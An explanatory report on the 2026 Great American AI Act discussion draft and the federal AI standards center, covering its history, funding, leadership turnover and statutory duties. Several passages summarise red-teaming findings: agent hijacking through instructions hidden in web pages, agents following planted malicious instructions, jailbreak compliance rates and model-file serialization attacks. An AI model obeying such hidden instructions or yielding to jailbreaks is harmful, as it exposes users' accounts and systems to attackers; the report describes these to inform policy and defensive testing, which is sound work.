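# The federal AI standards center and government use of AI in the Great American AI Act draft

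## What is the Great American AI Act draft?

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a proposed United States law on artificial intelligence (AI). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Its subjects range from safety duties for the companies that build the most powerful AI models to school lessons on AI and liquid cooling for data centers. Parts of it deal with how federal agencies use AI and with the legal standing of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, or the Center), a Commerce Department office that tests AI systems and develops voluntary guidance.

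### Release and sponsors

Four other House members backed the draft on the day it came out: Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft is meant to collect comments from experts, stakeholders and the public before a formal introduction. In the announcement, Peters called the draft a first step that "will not address all of the issues" businesses and families will face.

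President Donald Trump had issued an executive order on AI two days earlier. It set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan mentioned the order in their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but argued that an AI framework must be "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities." An executive order lacks that durability because the next president can withdraw it.

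### What a discussion draft is

A discussion draft is the text of a bill that its sponsors circulate before they formally introduce it. On introduction, a bill gets a number and goes to committees. The first page of this draft is dated June 2, 2026, names only Obernolte and Trahan, and leaves blank the bill number, the committee and the statement of the bill's purpose. The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, on July 23. It became H.R. 9925 and went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

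The draft has no legal force, and its sponsors can change it without a vote. They gave an email address for comments. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, they did not say whether or when they would introduce the bill. Franklin did say in the announcement that he looked forward to introducing it.

The draft also contains drafting errors. Section 102 defines "foreign adversary", but the term appears nowhere else in the section, and the working provisions refer to a "foreign competitor". Section 112 cites section 111 for a provision that is in section 102. It also requires audits of certain AI companies every six months, yet gives the Center's director a special power to demand them "more frequently than once every 12 months". Such errors are ordinary at this stage, but in places a reader has to guess what the drafters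 meant.

### The four titles

The draft has four main parts, which Congress calls titles.

- Title I, on frontier AI governance, would give the Center a basis in statute, place transparency and audit duties on developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations), and bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, the provision that drew the first objections.
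- Title II, on the workforce, would support AI education and have federal agencies collect better data on what AI does to jobs.
- Title III, on cybersecurity, would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats and offer grants to people who maintain critical open-source software.
- Title IV, on research, development and international cooperation, would set up programs for testing AI systems, open more federal data to AI developers and organize American work on international standards.

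Three federal bodies besides the Center come up often in discussions of these provisions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency and houses the Center. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), headed by the Comptroller General, is Congress's audit agency. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is the White House office that prepares the president's budget, and its memoranda set most of the rules for agencies' use of AI.

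GAO, which is part of the legislative branch, investigates how the government spends public money. James Saturno of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that neither the executive branch nor the courts treat GAO's opinions as controlling (Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). A GAO report can therefore embarrass an agency or persuade Congress to act, but it can't require the agency to change anything.

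### Codification, authorization and appropriation

To codify a government body is to give it a basis in a law passed by Congress, which the Center does not have. The executive branch created it under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new name and a new description of its role by announcement, as MacKenzie recounts in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The change did not require a vote in Congress, and Congress did not hold one.

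Section 102 of the draft would change that by adding a new section to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish the Center and another three months to appoint a director, who would have a long list of duties. A later secretary could not close the Center or drop any of those duties unless Congress changed the law. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that Obernolte wanted to codify the Center to make its work on AI evaluations and standards permanent. But section 102 has a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it.

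A statute also does not supply money. Congress normally handles spending in two steps, authorization and then appropriation, but the word "authorization" has two uses. Saturno describes the broad one, which covers any provision of law that defines what the government may do, including one that creates an agency. The narrower one is an "authorization of appropriations", a line that permits Congress to provide money later, often up to a stated amount. *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations*, a report on federal programs in fiscal year 2021, describes such a line as guidance to a future Congress. Section 102 is an authorization in both senses because it would create the Center and authorize $100 million for it in each of the fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029.

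An appropriation is the separate law that lets an agency commit and pay out money from the Treasury. Congress usually passes appropriations each year, and it may provide less than the authorized amount or nothing. The agency's legal duties remain even then, so a statute can require an agency to do something it has no money to do.

The mistake is easy to make. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* told readers that the draft would "appropriate $100 million per year", when its words are "authorized to be appropriated". If Congress passed the draft tomorrow exactly as written, the Center would not receive a dollar of that sum until a second law provided it. (Section 102 would also let the Center charge fees, which it could spend without a further appropriation.)

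Congress can also fund the Center without codifying it. Under House rules, a member may object to an appropriation for a purpose that no existing law authorizes, and an executive order does not count as authorization unless it derives from a statute. But a broad grant of authority to a parent agency can satisfy the rule, and the House can waive it because it only governs House debate. Once an appropriation becomes law, the agency can spend the money even if no authorization came first. Franklin said in the June 4 announcement that he had been securing additional funding for the Center through the fiscal 2027 appropriations process, an effort independent of the draft.

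Codification would mostly add a legal duty for the Commerce Secretary to maintain the Center and for its director to do particular work. It would also strengthen the Center's case for future funding, because members of Congress who want to fund it could cite a clear authorization.

### Two descriptions to check

FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, described the draft in its opening sentence as "laying groundwork" for writing the Center into law and as a call for "accountability" in the way the government takes up AI.

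The first is clearly based on section 102, and "laying groundwork" is a fair phrase for a text that nobody had yet introduced. The phrase leaves open what powers the codified Center would have and how long it would last. The second is less clear. The one concrete provision that FedScoop describes on agencies' own adoption of AI is a GAO evaluation of the government's progress, which could assess whether agencies use AI carefully or whether they use it enough.

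Three sections of the draft decide how far the first description holds:

- Section 102 would establish the Center, list its duties and authorize its funding.
- Section 111 would require large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. It would also require frontier developers above a lower revenue threshold to report serious safety incidents to the Center's director.
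- Section 112 would make the Center the licensing body for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that would check the large developers.

Four others bear on federal agencies and AI:

- Section 122 would require the GAO report, within a year of the law's passage.
- Section 141 would have the Commerce Secretary study how agencies deal with AI platforms over content, including attempts to pressure them into suppressing or promoting lawful speech.
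- Section 421 would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy draw up priorities for creating or improving public federal datasets on which developers could train and evaluate AI systems.
- Section 432 concerns "temporary fellows", people who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before doing AI work under the act, a fellow and the agency's head would have to certify that the fellow will not perform functions reserved for the government. Copies would go to OMB and to committees of Congress.

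### The summary and the text

The sponsors published Representative Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* alongside the draft. FedScoop relied on the summary for its account of the GAO report. The summary helps readers navigate the 269-page draft, but it has no legal standing and does not always match the draft. Where they differ, the draft governs because it is the text Congress would enact.

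The summary differs from the draft in some trivial ways. It describes a section 234 that is missing from the draft's table of contents, and it skips section 403. More importantly, it mentions the three-year limit on the bar against state laws but not the three-year sunsets on sections 102, 111 and 112, so someone who read only the summary would think the Center's new legal basis had no end date. Roll Call reported that the Center's authorities would end after three years, but FedScoop's article does not mention this.

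The summary and the draft text also differ on who receives emergency reports. According to the summary, a developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the draft text, the developer would make the 24-hour report to a law enforcement agency instead. The 15-day duty to tell the Center applies "except as provided" in that emergency rule, so it is unclear whether developers would have to report the most urgent incidents to the Center.

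On agencies' use of AI, the summary of section 432 covers the certifications but leaves out the yearly audits of temporary fellows that the text would require from agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs. That omission makes the draft look weaker on accountability than it is. For section 122, the draft's own heading is misleading. "Identification of risks and obstacles relating to artificial intelligence and Federal agencies" sounds like an inquiry into what could go wrong when agencies use AI. The summary's description, a report on "regulatory impediments to AI innovation", is much closer to what the section would have GAO write.

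## What is the federal AI standards center, and what has it done so far?

The Center mainly tests whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. It has had three names under two presidents, and all of its work depends on decisions that the executive branch can reverse.

### Origins

The Center began in 2023, though news reports disagree about the date. Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30 of that year, and two days later the Commerce Department announced that it would establish a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute had no director until February 2024 and signed its first agreements with AI companies in August 2024. MeriTalk correctly gives 2023 as the starting year, while FedScoop gives late 2024, which is after those agreements were signed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward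 safety* (2026) traces the Center to the 2023 executive order, which is close. The order gave NIST tasks on AI testing but did not mention an institute, and the department created one to help carry them out.

That detail helps explain how the institute outlived the order. Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, ending Biden's request that developers perform safety evaluations and report on models with potential military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The institute, by then a unit of NIST, stayed open. But its prospects looked poor weeks later, when Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety."

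### What changed in 2025

Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" from its title. In slides from that month, NIST (2025) described the new Center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI systems.

MeriTalk describes the institute's original aim as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust. The mission statement on NIST's current page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has a narrower focus on risk, limiting national security testing to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also places much more emphasis on foreign competition. The Center is supposed to compare American systems with those of adversaries, check adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and track how widely other countries'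 systems spread. It also represents American interests abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

Testing continued after the renaming. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published MacKenzie's account of the renaming, described it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Obernolte told colleagues at a 2026 hearing that the two versions of the office had many of the same functions. By then, the office's stated priorities had moved further from the original ones. The first focus area in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) was support for the spread and adoption of AI across the American economy. The others included secure deployment, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

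A related body also dropped "Safety" from its name a year later. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which the Biden administration set up to help develop guidelines, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. NIST said the new name reflected expanded goals that included innovation and adoption, according to The National (2026).

The Center's name has since changed again. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order makes the new term the government's preferred one in official documents. NIST now calls the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The draft dates from June and uses the older name, so enacting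 it unchanged would write into law a name that the government has already dropped.

### How the Center works without a statute

The Center has no legal powers of its own. It relies on NIST's powers, which include signing research agreements and publishing guidance, and on companies' willingness to take part.

The Center's agreements with developers matter most because they give it access to models that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. That month, the Commerce Department also disclosed that it had renegotiated the first two to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios reported that the agreements let the Center evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research with the developers.

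Companies can benefit from the Center's testing. In 2025 its researchers tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. They combined these flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

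Other federal bodies use the Center for technical help. A memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, covers evaluations of AI during procurement for USAi, a federal AI platform. This is the Center's most direct connection to agencies' own use of AI. The Center's mission statement also includes work on test methods with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Outside government, the Center has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, according to NIST's list of the Center's news.

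The rest of the center's work is voluntary guidance. Two recent NIST documents show how technical it can be. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of testing language models and recommends that evaluators use an explicit statistical model to analyze results. A score on a hundred test questions can describe performance on just those questions or estimate performance on similar ones, and the estimate has a wider margin of error. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and open problems in monitoring AI systems after release.

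The newest draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out on November 24, 2026. It concerns "uplift", the extent to which access to an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, including something dangerous. NIST will accept public comments until February 22, 2027.

### Published evaluations

In December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, an early example of testing before release. To test its cybersecurity skills, the American team gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best older model tested, including three cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. The result was useful mainly as a measure of progress from one model to the next. Public challenges are much tidier than real networks, so the score is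 weak evidence of how much damage o1 could have done.

The best-known evaluation under the new name came out on September 30, 2025, and compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The Center ran three DeepSeek models and four American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, through 19 benchmarks. It reported differences in both ability and security:

- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
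- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their way.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests. The figure for the American models was 8%.

The jailbreaking result is easier to interpret than the hijacking result, because readers can't work out from a ratio of 12 to 1 how often either group failed. Every figure also depends on the choice of comparison models. Still, a business considering DeepSeek for an agent with access to its email could use this information, and few other public bodies were providing it.

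In 2026 the Center turned to newer Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on May 1. It then assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, and GLM-5.3, released on August 14. The GLM-5.3 assessment is the newest single-model evaluation on NIST's list. All three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the Center did not need an agreement with either company and did not have to protect an unreleased product when it published.

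### The June 2 executive order

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a process for voluntary reviews of frontier models that is separate from the Center's. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), mostly concerns cybersecurity and never mentions the Center.

The main responsibility goes to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security). The Commerce Secretary has a consulting role, acting through NIST's director.

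| Task in the order | Who carries it out | Role of Commerce and NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Build classified tests of models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | NSA's director, after consulting CISA and White House officials, among others | None listed |
| Design a voluntary system for early government access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted |
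| Coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes | Treasury, with the national cyber director, NSA and CISA | None listed |

Under the voluntary system, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorize a mandatory license or preclearance requirement for new models.

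Much of this resembles what the Center was already doing with the same companies. But the new tests are classified and deal only with cyber capabilities, and an intelligence agency decides which models they cover. The Center's mission is to lead *unclassified* evaluations, and it also looks at biological and chemical risks. The order allows for coordination with other agencies "as appropriate", so the Center could take part, but nobody has to include it.

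A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the instruction, and the stated concern was that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Center would keep testing models internally. Some officials objected that the order had assigned a new group to do the Center's existing work.

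Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected to the pause in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was necessary but asked the administration to let the Center publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help outside researchers build better tests, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. A reasonable argument against publishing is that a detailed report on how a model can help hackers may itself be useful to them. That argument is stronger for an unreleased American model than for a Chinese one that anyone can already download.

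Some kinds of reports came out after the pause began: the assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the results of a joint exercise with the British institute. It remains uncertain how much the public will learn about American companies' models under the new process. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not say whether it would release the text, according to Semafor. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would allow for the Center's methods even if the order did not name the Center.

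Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* describes the Center's position in July more favorably. It says the White House had raised the profile of the Center's work and was using it as a key way to judge which models represented a real jump in capability. Both this account and the Journal's could be true if the Center was doing technical work for other officials while losing control over what happened to the results.

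### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced another body with a role in AI policy, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

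None of the members named in the first reports works for the Commerce Department. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026), an Associated Press story in ABC News, lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent's department helped lead the June review process, so the task force brings frontier AI policy closer to the officials who ran it.

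The larger question for the Center is who will write standards. The task force is supposed to implement the Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the White House and six frontier developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan, Clayton may allow industry leaders to create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. That organization could base its standards on the Center's test methods, or it could write its own methods, which would give companies less reason to bring their questions to NIST.

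So far the announcement has not taken any task away from the Center. The uplift guidance came out seven weeks later, and NIST still describes the Center as industry's primary government contact for testing. But the Center is now one of several bodies dealing with the same companies on the same subject, and the others have more direct access to the president.

### Leadership and staff

The Center had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days. Accounts of the departure differ. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department said it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized Burns had worked for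 Anthropic. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over the same month and resigned in July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The department had not yet chosen a permanent successor but expected to announce one within weeks. NIST Director Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became the Center's acting director about three weeks after being sworn in at NIST. In September, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) reported Raman's July appointment and mentioned no successor. Andrew Kane was the Center's chief of staff in March.

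NIST's page on the Center does not give its number of employees. In December 2025 the Center was seeking guest researchers, nonprofit partners and more employees because it had to complete seventeen assignments under the administration's AI policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Recruitment is harder because federal salaries top out at around $250,000, which America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls a fraction of what private companies offer even to median AI talent. The institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, also complains that the Center lacks a statute and adequate funding.

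### The risks of executive action

Although no statute establishes the Center, it has survived a change of party in the White House and the revocation of the order that led to its creation, and its agreements with companies have grown from two to five. Without a statute, it can also change direction quickly. It began testing AI agents as they became common and did not have to wait for Congress to amend a list of duties.

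The weakness is that the Center's survival and purpose depend on who is in office. A commerce secretary redefined its mission in one announcement, and White House officials could stop its public reports without having to publish or justify the instruction. Budd could respond only with a request, because no law required the Center to report anything. The effect on companies is harder to measure. A developer that hands over an unreleased model has to trust the Center to protect it, and that trust is harder to build when the terms, the director and the agency in charge of reviews can all change within a few months. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that cuts to agencies and contradictory policies undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

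A statute would fix only some of these problems. Under the draft, the commerce secretary would still choose the director, so the turnover of 2026 could have happened even if the draft had been law. The president could still have the NSA run classified tests. Congress can make an office permanent and require it to do certain work, but it can't easily make the White House listen to that office.

The administration says it supports codification. At the hearing, Obernolte argued that it was unhealthy for "every successive administration" to start a new agency, and Kratsios agreed that codifying the Center was an important part of Trump's AI agenda. But Obernolte valued the Center's model evaluations as tools for regulators of industries such as medicine or finance, while Kratsios wanted it to focus on standards, NIST's traditional strength. A law making the Center permanent would have to settle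 how much of each it should do.

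## What jobs would the draft give the center?

The draft would require the Center's director to carry out 27 duties. Section 5304, which section 102 would add to existing law, lists them from (A) to (AA) in no order of priority. They include both evaluations, which Obernolte valued the Center for, and standards, which Kratsios wanted it to focus on. They also include watermarks for AI-generated images and a list of occupations that need more training.

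American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the Center as the government's technical authority on frontier AI, which would develop voluntary standards and evaluate American and foreign systems. Those are its most important duties, but the draft also includes others. Most of the Center's duties apply to AI systems of any size, and some have little to do with testing.

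### Purposes and leadership

The Commerce Secretary would establish the Center for five purposes:

- to keep the United States ahead in AI research, development and evaluation, and in two technical qualities of AI systems, interpretability and adversarial robustness;
- to speed up secure innovation in AI and its adoption;
- to improve the security of the "U.S. technology stack", a term the draft leaves undefined but which usually means the chips, data centers and software that AI depends on;
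- to measure and reduce AI's risks to national security;
- to help companies adopt good practices and share information with the government.

None of the five mentions safety. An earlier version of section 5304 mentioned it in each of the four purposes it set for the Center. That version was in the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill that Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in April. The change matters most for harms unrelated to national security, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. The Center could still work on these harms under duty (J), which has it work with industry on the reliability of AI systems, but the draft wouldn't require it to.

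Before establishing the Center, the secretary would have to consult the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the secretaries of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and any other agency heads the secretary chose. None of them would have a veto. The secretary would then appoint the Center's director. The draft sets no qualifications or fixed term for the job and does not require Senate confirmation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a June 22 rewrite of a narrower bill on the Center, would require the director to have relevant experience.

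The draft also doesn't specify where in the Commerce Department the Center would sit. The April bill would have put NIST's director, or the director's designee, in charge of the Center. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a legal commentary on the draft, reads section 102 as moving the Center out of NIST and turning it into a regulatory agency. The text gives some support for that reading, since several duties have the Center's director collaborate with or assist NIST's laboratories as if they belonged to a different organization. But nothing in section 102 would stop the secretary from leaving the Center in NIST. Representative Jay Obernolte's summary places it only "within the Department of Commerce".

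Section 102 would also require the Executive Office of the President to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. It would let the director send assessments and recommendations to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through the Commerce Secretary.

This would improve on the Center's position under the June 2 executive order. But a president could argue that a process run by the Treasury and the NSA is not one the Executive Office "convened". The draft also gives the director no vote, and no remedy if the White House leaves the director out.

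### The 27 duties

The duties fall roughly into nine groups.

| Group | Duties | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Security guidance | A, H, I, P, Q, T | Protecting AI systems from attack and misuse; studying weak points in the supply of chips |
| Evaluations | B, F, Y | Testing American and foreign systems; research on capabilities and risks |
| Measurement methods | E, J, L, S, V | Finding better ways to measure AI systems; setting quality standards for scientific training data |
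| Synthetic content | K | Detecting and labeling AI-generated material |
| Tracking progress | D, R | Comparing AI progress across countries; listing occupations that need training |
| International work | C, G, M, AA | Working with allies on tests and standards |
| Advice | Z | Advising the secretary, the president and agencies |
| Help for federal agencies | N, O, U, W | Resources for agencies' own testing; meetings; uses of AI against fraud |
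| Private auditors | X | Licensing and overseeing IVOs |

Much of the list, from duty (F) to duty (W), closely follows the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which four senators from both parties introduced in February. The draft leaves out the Senate bill's definitions of terms such as red-teaming, synthetic content and watermarking. It also leaves out a consortium of researchers, companies and civil society groups that NIST's director would have had to consult every quarter. The draft's closest equivalent is duty (O), which calls for meetings twice a year with agencies, companies and anyone else the director considers appropriate.

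**Security guidance.** Duty (A) shows how technical the center's work could be. The director would work with NIST's laboratories and, where appropriate, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on voluntary standards against threats to AI systems. The draft names seven threats, including the model serialization attack. Developers save a trained model as a file, and some file formats can hold executable code alongside the model's numbers. An attacker can hide code in such a file that can run on the computer of anyone who loads the model. Guidance might explain which formats to avoid and how to scan a file before opening it.

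Duty (I) would have the Center set up AI "blue-teaming", which the Senate bill defines as checking an organization's AI system for vulnerabilities and offering ways to fix them.

**Evaluations.** Under duty (B), the Center would evaluate American systems and those of foreign competitors. It would also study how competitors adopt AI and look for security flaws or "malign foreign activities" that result from using those competitors' systems. The Center's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models would fit this duty, so the draft would mostly give a legal basis to work the Center already does.

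However, the draft would not require the Center to publish that work. White House officials could have ordered the June pause on public reports even if section 102 had been in force. The House Science Committee text explicitly permits the director to publish evaluations but doesn't require it either.

Duty (L) would have the Center catalog the tests that companies and academics use on AI systems and check whether the tests work. For example, a model may score well on a public test because the questions and answers were in its training data. To check for this, the Center could write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the model scores as well on them.

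**Synthetic content.** Duty (K) covers tools and voluntary guidelines for detecting AI-generated material, tracing where content came from and labeling it. One labeling method is a watermark, a hidden signal meant to be hard to remove. The Center would also evaluate software that adds or detects labels. For example, its staff might crop and compress a watermarked image, then check whether the software still detects the watermark. Platforms would not have to use any of this work.

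**Tracking progress.** Under duty (D), the Center would compare how far the United States and its competitors have come toward "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence". The draft names no milestones, so the director would have to choose them, and the choice could affect who appears to be ahead. The Center would also compare standards and security practices. Under duty (R), the other duty in this group, the director would work with the Labor Secretary to keep a list of high-priority occupations for AI-related training, which is an odd fit for a testing office.

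Duty (G) would have the Center support red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and work with allies to build places for such tests. The Center already runs joint exercises with its British counterpart.

Duty (Z) is to advise the Commerce Secretary, the president and other agencies on the safety, security and assessment of advanced AI. Apart from the auditing regime, it is the only duty that mentions safety. If an evaluation found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, this duty and the direct line to the National Security Council would let the director warn the White House without first persuading the secretary.

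### Interpretability and adversarial robustness

Section 102 defines only two technical terms. "AI interpretability" is the degree to which people can accurately understand, explain and evaluate what happens inside a model, including how it represents concepts, weighs factors, forms plans and arrives at an output. The term also covers whether people can find the cause when a model does something unexpected, harmful or deceptive.

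Suppose an AI agent at a bank approves a fraudulent payment. Ordinary testing can measure how often this happens. Interpretability researchers try to find out why, which could show whether the agent would make the same mistake in untested situations. The definition treats interpretability as a matter of degree, but researchers have no agreed scale for it. The Center would have to help develop one before it could set a meaningful standard.

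"Adversarial robustness" is how well a model keeps its integrity, reliability, security and privacy when someone exploits a vulnerability. This is easier to measure. The Center measured one kind in 2025, when it tried a common jailbreak on DeepSeek and American models. The result applies only to that kind of attack, because a model that resists one jailbreak may fail against another.

### The annual report

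The director would report each year to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, within 90 days of the president's budget. The report would have seven parts:

- the Center's budget;
- its coordination with other agencies;
- its goals and the metrics for judging its work;
- trends in computing, energy, chips and the AI workforce, including "strategic bottlenecks" that might call for new laws or for deregulation;
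- how American AI compares with foreign competitors' in capabilities, adoption and infrastructure;
- gaps in the Center's own staff and ways to fill them;
- security-relevant capabilities that AI systems have now or could plausibly gain in the coming years.

The last part would probably be the most useful to Congress. Every year, two committees would receive the Center's assessment of dangerous capabilities. The draft does not require a public version, so the committees might be the only readers, and they would not necessarily get results for particular models.

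The deadline for the first report would also almost certainly have passed before Congress could enact the law. That report would be for fiscal year 2027, and the president's budget for that year was due in February 2026, four months before the draft came out.

### Work for NIST and the Energy Department

Several projects close to the Center's work would go to other officials.

The center's largest job would be the testbed program in section 401. A testbed is a physical or virtual facility for running tests that others can repeat. Within a year, the Energy Secretary and the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who is also NIST's director, would set up the program. It would bring together the Energy Department's national laboratories, NIST, companies and others to test AI systems. The two officials would coordinate with the director of the National Science Foundation.

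The program would have to develop automated tests that others can reproduce, and versions that need different amounts of computing power, which would help groups without a large data center. Its first priority would be security risks, such as whether AI can carry out cyberattacks on its own or help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The program could use classified testbeds at the national laboratories. It would also hold a hackathon to find security flaws, and consider whether its tests work for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which someone could use to design a pathogen. Companies that sell general-purpose models, AI agents or robots could volunteer their products for testing.

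The Energy Department's testing program would overlap heavily with the Center's evaluations, yet sections 401 to 403 never mention the Center. There are good reasons to involve the department, which has powerful computers, experience with nuclear secrets and places to run classified tests. But a company with a new model could face two voluntary federal testing programs with similar questions about the same dangers.

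Sharing the results could be difficult too. Section 401 restricts a company's confidential information to the company and "the personnel of the Program". The Center's staff could not see that information unless they were part of the program.

Section 402 tells the Commerce Secretary to make sure that the testbed program doesn't repeat the work of the Energy Department's research entities or of private companies. The Center is neither, so this rule doesn't prevent overlap between the program and the Center. The section also requires payment for any Energy Department resources that NIST or the National Science Foundation uses, but lets the *Commerce* Secretary waive the requirement if that would help carry out a Commerce Department mission.

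Section 403 would require a progress report within a year of the law's passage. The program has the same deadline to start, so the report could cover a program that had been open for less than a week. A fuller evaluation would follow within three years of the program's start. The program would last seven years, so it could continue after the Center's legal basis expires.

Section 123 would give NIST a separate project. Within 180 days, its director would start a pilot program to design a template for documenting AI models. Developers could use it to list their name and place of incorporation, along with the model's name, release date, languages, terms of service and knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains no information. Users of the template could complete only the parts relevant to them. NIST would publish a draft for at least 60 days of public comment and, a year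 after the pilot began, report to Congress on whether the program worked.

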